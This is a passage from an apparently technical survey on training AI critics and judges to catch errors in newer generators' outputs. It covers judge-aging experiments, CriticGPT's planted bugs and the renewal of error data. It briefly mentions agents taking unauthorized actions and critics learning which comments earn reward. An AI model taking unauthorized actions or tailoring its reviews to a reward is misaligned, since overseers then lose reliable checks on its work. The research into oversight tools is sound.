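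Pandit and colleagues offer another, weaker reason for optimism. They compared the share of steps that each frontier model wrote correctly with the share of all its steps that it later judged accurately. The second share was higher on nearly all problems, so they suggest that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator. But the two shares would be equal for a verifier that accepted every step, because it would be wrong only about the errors. A higher second share shows that the verifier can detect some errors, but not that it can find most of them.

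A developer that upgrades both its generator and its critic needs to know whether the critic improves faster than the errors get harder to catch. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 used one fixed set of solutions, so it measures only the critic's improvement. GPT-5 and the three frontier generators date from 2025, and the results may not hold for later verifiers or for the errors of later generators.

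### Trained and untrained checkers on newer solutions

The general-purpose verifiers had no critic training data that could go out of date, so their results point to errors that are harder to detect, and partly to mistakes that the verifiers share with the generators. Greater familiarity with older models' writing can't easily explain why the verifiers detected errors at different rates for generators released around the same time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

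*Hard2Verify* also tests specially trained checkers. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. It was among the best on ProcessBench, an older test with solutions from weaker generators, but its score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 there to 37.3 on the frontier models' solutions. Taken alone, this drop looks like clear evidence that the checker's training data has gone out of date.

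But Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model without that training, fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5. The newer test had harder problems and stronger generators, and 78.5% of its solutions answered open-ended questions, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Even a checker trained on new examples could lose much of its score because of these differences.

The process reward model also had a mismatch that newer solutions labeled under the same rule wouldn't fix. Pandit and colleagues explain that such models learn whether a step could still lead to the right final answer. In a proof, a step can lead toward the conclusion and still lack the justification it needs. To teach a checker to reject that step, a developer has to change the labeling rule.

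Only a retraining test, like the one Singh and colleagues used to measure the refresh advantage, can show how much of such a loss comes from old data.

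## Experiments that train a judge on older outputs and test it on newer ones

Singh and colleagues ran their retraining test on judges at Salesforce, checking each on both older and newer outputs. This is the most direct test so far of whether a judge's training data goes out of date.

### How the experiment worked

The answers came from nine open models released between June 2024 and March 2025. Singh and colleagues sorted the models by accuracy into a "weak" group of four and a "strong" group of five. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong models 42% to 50%. The weak models are mostly older, but one of them, Ministral-8B, came out a month after two of the strong models.

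Each generator answered every question 20 times. The researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same generator, so a judge couldn't choose by recognizing which model wrote each answer. The older and newer sets used the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. Each DeepScaleR training set contained 70,000 pairs, drawn from three generators.

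The researchers turned three models into judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. No judge saw its own base model's answers. GPT-4o wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair, and the answer key showed which verdicts were right. The judges learned from these explanations in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict.
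- Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favor those explanations over ones that reached the wrong verdict.
- SFT+DPO does both at once.

Combining three models, three recipes and two sets of training data produced 18 judges for mathematics. Each test set had 2,500 pairs of answers. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and scored a point only if it chose the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

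### Four scores for an aging judge

Write A(old, new) for the accuracy of a judge trained on older outputs and tested on newer ones, and so on for the other combinations. Singh and colleagues define four scores:

- future-proofing = A(old, new) − A(old, old)
- refresh advantage = A(new, new) − A(old, new)
- backward compatibility = A(new, old) − A(old, old)
- compatibility shift = A(new, old) − A(new, new)

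Future-proofing measures how the performance of a judge trained on older outputs changes when the generators improve, and a negative score means it gets worse. Backward compatibility measures whether a refreshed judge, trained on newer outputs, still judges older ones well. Compatibility shift compares the refreshed judge's accuracy on older and newer outputs.

For example, Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO on older outputs scored 71.4% on older outputs and 65.2% on newer ones, so its future-proofing was −6.2 points. The refreshed version scored 71.1% on newer outputs, 5.9 points above the original judge (the refresh advantage). It scored 68.5% on older outputs, which was 2.9 points below the original judge (a backward compatibility of −2.9) and 2.6 points below its own score on newer outputs (a compatibility shift of −2.6).

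### Results in mathematics

The results for all nine pairs of judges were as follows, in percent. The last two columns are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding:

| Judge | Old judge, older outputs | Old judge, newer outputs | Refreshed judge, newer outputs | Refreshed judge, older outputs | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 | −4.2 | 0.3 |
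| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 | −1.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 | −3.2 | 4.4 |
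| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 | −6.2 | 5.9 |

Every old judge did worse on newer outputs, by 0.9 to 6.2 points (3.6 on average). On those outputs, every refreshed judge beat its old counterpart, by 0.3 to 7.6 points (4.1 on average).

With 2,500 pairs, chance alone could produce a difference of one or two points for a single judge, so the smallest losses and gains may be noise. The consistent direction across the nine judges is stronger evidence, but their results aren't independent because they shared test sets.

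SFT judges gained the least from fresh data. Singh and colleagues also conclude that larger judges gain more, but their mathematics results don't support this. They attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B trained with DPO, but the accuracies in their appendix show that Ministral-8B trained with SFT+DPO made that gain. With DPO alone, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B 4.3.

### How much of the loss comes from old data

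The definitions give a way to divide an old judge's loss. Adding and subtracting A(new, new) in the formula for future-proofing gives:

future-proofing = A(new, new) − A(old, old) − refresh advantage

The difference A(new, new) − A(old, old) is the change in accuracy from old to new outputs when each judge's training data matches the outputs it checks. If it is negative, the newer outputs are harder even for a judge trained on them.

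Two judges have similar losses for very different reasons. Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT loses 4.15 points (42.21 − 46.06 − 0.30 = −4.15). Fresh data recovers only 0.3 of those points, so nearly all of the loss comes from harder material. Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO loses 6.20 points (71.14 − 71.41 − 5.93 = −6.20), and nearly all of that loss comes from aging, since fresh data recovers 5.9 points.

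In six of the nine cases, the refreshed judge did better on newer outputs than the old judge had done on older ones, so fresh data more than recovered the loss. The main exceptions were the two smaller models trained with SFT. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.3 points from fresh data with SFT but 4.0 with SFT+DPO. A judge trained only to imitate good explanations may learn too little from the newer examples, so a small gain doesn't always mean that the errors are too hard for a judge of that size to detect.

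The untrained versions of the three models also did worse on newer outputs, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Similarly, untrained verifiers caught fewer of stronger generators' errors in the experiments with a fixed verifier. In these experiments, training on the newer outputs usually recovered the loss, so outputs that are harder for an untrained checker may not stay harder after training.

Averaged over the nine judges, training on older outputs raised accuracy by 19.4 points on older outputs and 19.3 points on newer ones, compared with no training. Training on newer outputs raised accuracy on newer outputs by 23.3 points, so the older data provided about 83% of the gain from newer data.

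### Better data or better-matched data

Newer training data could help a judge because it resembles the outputs being judged, or because stronger generators' answers are better training examples for any judge. Only the first explanation means that old data can become less useful as generators change, since under the second it was always less useful than the newer data.

Backward compatibility helps to separate the two effects. Suppose that switching to newer data brings a general benefit *g* on all outputs. Suppose also that it brings a matching benefit *m* on newer outputs and an equal penalty on older ones. Then:

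refresh advantage = *g* + *m*

backward compatibility = *g* − *m*

so *m* is half the difference between the two scores, and *g* is half their sum. On the mathematics problems, the refresh advantage averaged 4.1 points and backward compatibility averaged −1.1. That gives about 2.6 points for matching and 1.5 for generally better data.

The split varies widely between judges. Ministral-8B trained with SFT+DPO had the largest refresh advantage, 7.6 points, but the newer data also made it 2.1 points better on older outputs. By this calculation, about 4.9 points of its gain came from better data and only 2.8 from a better match. These are rough estimates because the calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the matching benefit and penalty are equal.

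Refreshed judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better on older outputs. A company that still serves an older model could therefore usually replace its old judge with the refreshed one and lose little performance.

### General-knowledge questions

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, business and psychology. The older generators were right 35% to 43% of the time and the newer ones 56% to 69%.

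The old judges lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points, less than on mathematics. Retraining gained between 1.3 and 4.4 points, which was more than the loss in all six cases. Backward compatibility averaged +0.7, and the same calculation as before gives about 1.0 point for matching and 1.7 for generally better data. Old training data seems to be less of a problem for these questions than for hard mathematics. But the MMLU-Pro training sets held only 10,000 pairs, and judges with less training on older outputs may lose less when the outputs change.

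### A bigger judge or newer data

In practice, developers replace a judge's base model as well as its training data. The results allow a comparison of these two changes because Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B were trained on the same generators' answers. On newer mathematics outputs, Ministral-8B trained with SFT+DPO scored 53.3% with old data and 60.9% with new data, while Mistral-24B scored 65.2% with old data. The larger judge with old data also beat the smaller one with new data under the other two training recipes, and under all three on MMLU-Pro.

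The training recipe also made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.9% on newer outputs when trained on old data with DPO and 55.3% when trained on the same data with SFT+DPO. A developer whose judge underperforms should therefore check the recipe and base model before blaming old data. Fresh data is still worth having after that, since Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO gained another 5.9 points from it.

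### Updating an old judge instead of replacing it

A developer might save money by training an old judge further on newer outputs, which is called continual training. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with the DPO judges. They had already trained each old judge for three passes over the older pairs, and they then trained it for one pass over the newer pairs. The extra training took about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 to train a judge from scratch.

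Accuracy on newer outputs, in percent, was as follows:

| Judge, trained with DPO | Old judge | Old judge with further training | Refreshed judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Further training improved Llama-3.1-8B by 3.3 points but barely improved the other two. Judges trained from scratch were still about four points better in every case.

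Singh and colleagues conclude instead that, for newer outputs, the benefit of retraining from scratch over continual training largely disappears. They cite a chart in which the "refresh advantage" of continual training is close to zero for two models. But the chart's values match the continually trained judge's gain over the old judge, not the retrained judge's lead over the continually trained one. The values near zero therefore mean that continual training barely improved the judge for those two models.

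One likely reason for the poor result is that the older and newer training pairs used the same questions. On newer answers to those questions, Ministral-8B improved by 3.0 points after the update and Mistral-24B by 3.3. The judges may have learned more about those particular questions and little that carried over to others. A second version of the experiment, with a setting that let the judges move further from their starting point, also supports this explanation. Ministral-8B improved by 4.9 points on familiar questions but got 1.7 points worse on new ones. Mistral-24B improved by 1.6 points on familiar questions but got 3.0 points worse on new ones.

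Continual training might still work. The updated judges saw the newer pairs once, while the refreshed judges saw them three times, and nobody tested updating a judge on new questions. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to doing so. One model writes new tasks, a second attempts them, and the system updates a judge each time the second model improves. Over several rounds, the judge's average score on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.61 to 93.95, with most of the gain on hard comparisons. Repeated updates evidently didn't damage the judge's general ability. But a fixed benchmark can't measure how much worse a judge without the updates would have done on the improved model's answers.

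### New questions as a second source of aging

Training data can also go out of date because people start asking different questions. To measure this, Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to its training questions and on answers to questions that weren't in its training data. Both sets of answers came from the same group of generators.

In mathematics, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on unseen questions. The largest loss was 10.2 points and the average was 4.9, more than the 3.6 points that the old judges lost when the generators changed. The untrained models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by less than two points, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. On MMLU-Pro, the losses ranged from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

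The losses from unseen questions and newer generators can add up. Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO on older outputs scored 76.9% on older generators' answers to familiar questions, 71.4% on their answers to unseen questions, and 65.2% on newer generators' answers to unseen questions. Nearly half of the total loss of 11.7 points came from the change in questions, so producing new answers to the old questions would not reduce that part.

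Testing judges on questions from their training set would also overstate the benefit of fresh data by about half. On newer answers to those questions, the refreshed judges beat the old ones by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 4.1 on unseen questions.

All the unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the loss could be much greater when users move to new kinds of task. Huang, Bu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that trained judges could beat GPT-4 on tests similar to their training data but generalized less well than GPT-4 to other tests.

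*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) suggests that changing the questions can matter more than changing the model that answers them. It tests small verifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. A verifier built for Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly worse at checking answers by Phi-3.5-mini than a verifier built for Phi itself. Changing the questions had mixed effects, measured by how often a verifier ranks a right answer above a wrong one (guessing gives 0.50). A verifier trained on school math problems scored 0.84 on competition problems, but one trained on competition problems scored only 0.53 on simple algebra, even though those questions are easier.

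### How fast the data aged

The earliest and latest generators in the study came out nine months apart, but the average gap between the older and newer generators whose answers each judge saw was five to six months. Over that time, old judges lost an average of 3.6 points on mathematics and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. Refreshing them gained 4.1 points on mathematics and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro.

This loss can't be reliably projected forward as a monthly rate, because the study compares only two groups and can't show whether the loss grows steadily, levels off or speeds up. The generators' accuracy also roughly doubled between the groups. If the loss depends on how much the generators improve, it could build up much faster when development is fast than when it is slow.

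The newer generators were often larger, with 7 to 70 billion parameters compared with 7 to 9 billion for the older ones. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B allow a comparison at the same size. They were released three months apart and scored 24% and 42% respectively on the mathematics problems. But the researchers pooled Qwen2.5-7B's answers with those of larger models, so the results don't show how a judge trained on Qwen2-7B's answers would do on Qwen2.5-7B's alone.

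### What carries over to critics

The study used only natural errors, which are easy to identify with an answer key. It doesn't show whether planted errors go out of date faster or slower than natural ones.

The newer generators made fewer errors than the older ones but still got at least half of the mathematics problems wrong, and all of these models are well behind today's best. Every pair also contained exactly one wrong answer, so a judge never had to decide whether there was an error at all, which a critic must do. A critic's false-alarm rate matters more as errors become rarer.

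The researchers' filtering probably left out some of the hardest errors. They dropped a question for a generator if all 20 of that generator's answers were wrong, which excludes errors the generator makes every time. They also dropped training pairs on which GPT-4o, the teacher, never reached the right verdict. If newer generators make more errors that GPT-4o can't detect, the fresh training data would have contained few of them, and a better teacher might have produced a larger refresh advantage.

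The judges also saw only answers that could be marked right or wrong against an answer key. A solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as right. The test therefore doesn't measure how well an old judge would detect a missing step in a proof or a function that does something the user didn't ask for. It also didn't score the judges' explanations, the part of their output closest to a critique.

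### Evidence from other trained checkers

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment yet, or an equivalent test of process reward models. Two papers describe how such models can become poorly suited to the solutions they score. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two sources of mismatch, harder questions and different solution steps. Models of different types and sizes write different steps even on the same question, so a reward model trained on one generator's solutions may not suit another's. The paper proposes looking up similar questions and showing them to the reward model when it scores a solution. This improved performance, so developers may be able to adapt a reward model to new questions without retraining it each time.

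The format of the outputs can change too. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) notes that most process reward models were trained on orderly, step-by-step solutions, whereas reasoning models also produce long thinking traces before they answer. The researchers built a new reward model to score both the traces and the solutions, because reweighting the old examples couldn't have added the new format to the training data.

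A trained code verifier caught a smaller share of errors as they became less like those in its training data. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that the verifier rejected 91% of faulty programs made with familiar editing rules and 84% of those made with rules it hadn't seen. It rejected 79% of faulty variants from a generator left out of its training and 74% of wrong repairs that independent systems had produced naturally. The rates fell in the same order for every version of the verifier tested, so the later groups may have been harder to judge. Without a second verifier trained on the natural repairs, we can't tell how much of the fall from 91% to 74% came from outdated training data and how much from harder material.

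Checks that depend less on how an answer is written may stay useful longer. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a language model writes small programs to check outputs, using GPT-4.1's outputs as examples. These programs often worked well on another model's outputs, raising the F1 score by up to 54.4 points, though some transferred only weakly and a few gave no improvement. A program that tests a fixed rule of the task can catch violations by any generator, as long as they take a form the program can detect. It helps less when a generator misreads the request, because the output may still satisfy every written rule.

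## What CriticGPT's planted bugs show

Unlike the judges in Singh and colleagues' experiment, CriticGPT learned mostly from planted errors, and it is the main example of such a critic. OpenAI tested it on both planted and natural bugs, so the results show how well training on planted bugs prepares a critic for natural ones.

### How contractors planted the bugs

McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT, keeping answers that were at least half Python code. Contractors edited each answer to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.

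In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's answer uses `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates *n* separate lists. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but puts the same list in every position. If the user adds an item to the first list, that item appears in all of them.

The contractors also had a critic to test each bug against. If it caught the bug in all three attempts, the contractor was supposed to find a trickier one. If a critic catches a bug with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in three is 1 − *q*³. A bug with a 95% chance of being caught on each attempt would pass 14% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would pass 49% of the time. The rule therefore mainly excludes bugs that the critic almost always catches. OpenAI didn't strictly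 enforce it, but McAleese and colleagues found that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler.

OpenAI twice updated the critic that contractors had to get their bugs past. Much of the training data was designed to get past ChatGPT acting as a critic, and much of it to get past an early CriticGPT. The updates made the contractors think of bugs that a better critic would miss, but they still inserted those bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

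After planting a bug, the contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor also rated whether each critique named the planted bug, missed other severe problems, made trivial complaints or invented problems. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. The finished system chooses from 28 candidate critiques of each answer, based on their reward-model scores and the number of passages they comment on.

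### Evidence that the training transfers

The natural bugs in the tests came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. On these answers, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The published range of 59.6% to 65.8% is only a 69% confidence interval. A conventional 95% interval would be about 57% to 69%, which still favors CriticGPT.

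OpenAI attributes this preference partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems, so it doesn't show that CriticGPT found more bugs. The comparison also put CriticGPT at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had much more training. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training setup closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher detection rate than this version on natural bugs. This is the paper's clearest evidence that data built mostly from planted bugs can train a critic to find natural ones.

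McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on critiques of unmodified answers. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4, not people, scored this test. The researchers suspect this happened because raters agreed less when there was no known bug, which gave the reward model less reliable rankings to learn from. The result therefore may not mean that planted bugs are better training material than natural ones.

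Trębacz and colleagues had similar trouble evaluating OpenAI's later code reviewer. Even experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. If unreliable ratings explain the poor results on unmodified answers, much of the benefit of planting bugs comes from knowing where they are, and that benefit doesn't shrink as the models writing the code change. Natural bugs with equally good descriptions might have worked just as well, but the CriticGPT researchers didn't train a critic on such bugs.

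In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers came from tasks that didn't involve code, unlike the critic's training data. When the critic claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication, a second rater who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

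The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. The difference reflects both how well the critic picked out suspicious answers and how much its comments helped reviewers. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms, which OpenAI says sometimes happens. In the other 76% of cases, the criticism didn't lead to a substantial downgrade. Still, a critic trained on planted Python bugs helped people find natural errors that a first rater had missed in other kinds of work.

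### What the critic learned to leave out

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 62.8% of the time on natural ones. This is partly because people find the natural bugs easier to spot and write better critiques of them. But CriticGPT without the search also did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer in the planted set.

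The way contractors ranked critiques may have encouraged this. A contractor who has just planted a bug will tend to favor critiques that name it. A comment about another kind of problem is less likely to raise a critique's ranking, and may lower it if the contractor thinks the comment is trivial. Over many rankings, the critic could learn which kinds of comment earn a reward.

The search, which pushes the critic to comment on more passages, made up for some of this. It generally improved results on both planted and natural bugs, so the critic may still be able to detect some of the errors it had learned to leave out. A developer could get the critic to report these by asking for longer critiques instead of collecting new data, though longer critiques also contain more false claims.

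The natural bugs and the code that bugs were planted in both came from ChatGPT, so this omission isn't a sign that the training data went out of date. But leaving out the same types of bug would weaken the critic more if a newer generator made more errors of those types.

Even planted errors of the right type may not be enough to teach a model to correct itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to notice and correct mistakes in their own working. For four-digit multiplication, the researchers studied models' mistakes and wrote rules to imitate them. They planted errors in a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with a line marking it as a mistake, then the correct step.

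For Google's gemma-3, the rules exactly reproduced 99% of a sample of natural errors within 10,000 tries. Yet after training, the model recognized 83% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones. Another model, Qwen2.5, did better, recognizing 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's natural errors depend on their context, and that errors planted at random places don't reproduce this dependence.

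These models were checking errors that their own base model tended to make, so they may have had the kind of blind spot that Jin and colleagues found with medical questions. A critic built on a different model might have less trouble. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a planted dataset only by whether its list of error types looks right.

### Harder bugs of possibly the wrong kinds

In the CriticGPT tests, the planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs, and more severe on average. If later models also make errors that are harder to catch, training on the planted bugs may have partly prepared the critic for them.

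However, as McAleese and colleagues note, a person had already caught every natural bug in the test set. The comparison leaves out the natural bugs that raters overlooked, so it can't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs in general.

Other studies have found planted bugs easier to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review code that describes digital circuits. For each of 42 designs, the models judged one version with a natural bug, written by a language model, and another with a bug planted by rule, such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a natural one is part of code that a model generated to look right.

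*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger difference for language models reviewing software changes. Their F1 score was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real samples. The planted bugs typically affected only five lines and followed familiar patterns. The models did far worse on large changes than on small ones, so the size of the real changes may explain part of the difference.

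How hard a planted bug is to find therefore depends on how it was made. OpenAI's contractors tested their bugs against a critic and could replace any that were too easy, whereas a rule that swaps operators plants bugs without that check.

Planted bugs may also differ in type from the errors later models make. A contractor who edits part of a working answer usually leaves its overall plan in place, so the method imitates slips in carrying out a plan better than it imitates programs that solve the wrong problem entirely. OpenAI acknowledges that its method focused on errors that a reviewer can point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer. Editing finished code also can't reproduce an agent's unauthorized action.

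Gao and colleagues point out that models learn from human code that contains mistakes, so their bugs often resemble common human ones. Contractors who draw on their own experience may therefore plant some bugs that later models will also make.

Training on simple bugs can also help with more complicated ones. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs with planted single-line bugs. The models then made more precise repairs to bugs that affected several lines or involved a whole code repository. The share of their edited lines that were needed rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. They also fixed more of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The study tested repair rather than criticism, but it suggests that a set of planted bugs doesn't need an example of every complicated bug.

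The same study shows a risk of training only on faulty code. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded their smallest model just for passing tests, it became more likely to edit programs that were already correct. It left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards. With a reward that also favored necessary edits, it left 48.0% unchanged, although the training data still contained no correct programs. A developer using planted errors may therefore be able to limit false alarms by changing the reward. CriticGPT's training had some protection of this kind, because contractors marked critiques that included made-up problems.

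### Wrong solutions to competition problems

An early version of the critic gave people little or no help with much harder code. McAleese and colleagues took programming-competition problems, had ChatGPT attempt each one many times, and paired a solution that passed the problem's tests with one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code.

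The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The critiques improved it only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The critic couldn't spot the bugs in these wrong solutions.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was an imbalance in computing power. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve a problem this hard, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. If ChatGPT succeeded once in 200 attempts, for example, it would take 200 attempts to find the correct solution, while the critic would have one attempt to show why the incorrect one was wrong. The researchers did little to test whether more computing power would improve the critic, and this early version didn't use the search.

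Later results from OpenAI suggest that checking code doesn't always take as much computation as writing it. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much their newer reviewer could reason before commenting. Even with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious issues in their test set. But the set held only issues that an earlier reviewer could find, and reducing the reasoning hurt detection more on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

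Another possible explanation is that the critic could not solve the problems. It was about the size of GPT-4, and ChatGPT rarely found a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that even their better verifiers did poorly on problems that generators usually got wrong.

This may be the CriticGPT test closest to the work a critic will do on later generators' output. As a generator gets better at ordinary requests, a larger share of its remaining errors will come from problems near the limit of its ability. But the experiment doesn't show that the planted bugs were out of date. To test that, the researchers would have needed to train a second critic on wrong solutions to competition problems.

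### The missing test across generations

CriticGPT's results come from a single family of models. ChatGPT wrote both the code in which bugs were planted and the answers containing natural bugs, and OpenAI built CriticGPT from the same starting model as ChatGPT. The 62.7% preference is therefore evidence that training on planted bugs helps with natural bugs from the same model, but it can't show how the critic would do on bugs from a later model.

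Researchers outside OpenAI can't run that test with the original data, which McAleese and colleagues withheld because it came from material used to train ChatGPT. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. They don't mention planted bugs, so CriticGPT's replacement by a newer reviewer isn't evidence that the old bug types had stopped being useful.

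A direct test would be to train one critic on errors planted in an older model's outputs and another on errors planted in a newer model's outputs, then compare them on the newer model's natural errors. No known published study has run this test, or a version of it with only the first critic.

The closest study is *HalluPeer* (2026), which trains detectors to find false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. Qwen3-32B planted the errors in the training data. The detectors did almost as well on errors planted by two other models, with F1 scores changing by 0.01 to 0.02 on average in one of the three tasks. But both those models came out a few months before Qwen3-32B, so this doesn't test whether the training data would work on a newer model's errors.

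The researchers also tried the detectors on 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 conference, in which they had identified 20 genuine errors of this kind. The best detector found all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only about 7% of its flags were right. Twenty errors are also too few for a precise estimate, since a detector that catches 86% of such errors would find all 20 about once in 20 tests. The test also covered reviewers' mistakes rather than a newer model's.

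*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a detector trained on mathematical answers by GPT-4o-mini. The detector worked well on answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen2.5 model, but less well on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was the newest of the three, but it also came from a different developer, so this one result can't show that its newness was the cause.

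Outside researchers may also struggle to get the natural errors that a direct test needs. *Tricky²* (2026), a dataset of programs containing both human bugs and bugs planted by OpenAI models, says collecting natural model errors at scale is infeasible. Researchers often can't tell which code a model wrote, and much of that code is in private repositories. But AI developers can collect errors from their own models' answers, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT's natural test set.

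## How developers renew error data as models change

Renewing training data is an established practice for reward models. When Meta built Llama 2 in 2023, its researchers collected new preference data for each new version of the chat model, so they kept training the reward model on outputs like those it would score next.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a test of this practice on two tasks with a robot arm. After each round of training, researchers refitted the reward model to the robot's latest attempts. Two rounds raised the success rate from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on the other. These gains were 8 to 12 percentage points larger than when the researchers kept the original reward model.

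Refreshing error data between training rounds, rather than during them, lets developers keep the reward model fixed within each round. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a fixed reward model gives the generator a stable target. When the reward model does change, some robotics systems rescore every stored attempt so that old and new scores remain comparable.

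Critics are harder to renew because they need outputs with known errors. Developers can get these from people, a current model, a contest between two models, the generator's own failures, or a critic that makes its own training data.

### New errors planted by people

The simplest method is to repeat the CriticGPT procedure on a new generator's answers, with contractors testing the bugs they insert against the latest critic.

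When contractors insert bugs into code written by the current generator, the code is up to date, but the kinds of bug still depend on what the contractors think of. Showing them the generator's recent failures could help, and this takes far fewer natural errors than training a critic on them.

Better generators also make planted bugs easier to grade fairly, because fewer of their answers already contain a bug that nobody has noticed. When an answer does contain one, a critique that names only that bug is right, but the contractor may mark it down for missing the planted one. This could affect up to as many answers as the generator gets wrong, for example 30% for a weaker generator and 5% for a better one.

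The main expense is skilled labor, and developers probably need more of it as outputs become longer and more difficult. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that labeling mathematical proofs by hand takes longer as problems get harder and errors subtler. Planting a convincing error in such a proof probably takes longer too.

### Bugs written by a current model

A language model can plant bugs much faster than contractors can, and a developer can switch to a newer model when one comes out. Most recent work trains coding agents to repair bugs rather than critics to describe them, but it also requires making realistic bugs.

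Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared four sources of bugs:

- R2E-Gym reverses changes that programmers made to real software.
- SWE-smith uses editing rules, along with models that rewrite single functions or undo past changes.
- BugInstruct tells an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to plant a subtle bug.
- FeatAdd tells the same agent to add a new feature without breaking anything, and keeps the result if an existing test fails.

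Three models tried to repair the bugs. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs, then on another 1,200 from one of the four sources. The results were as follows, in percent except for the number of files:

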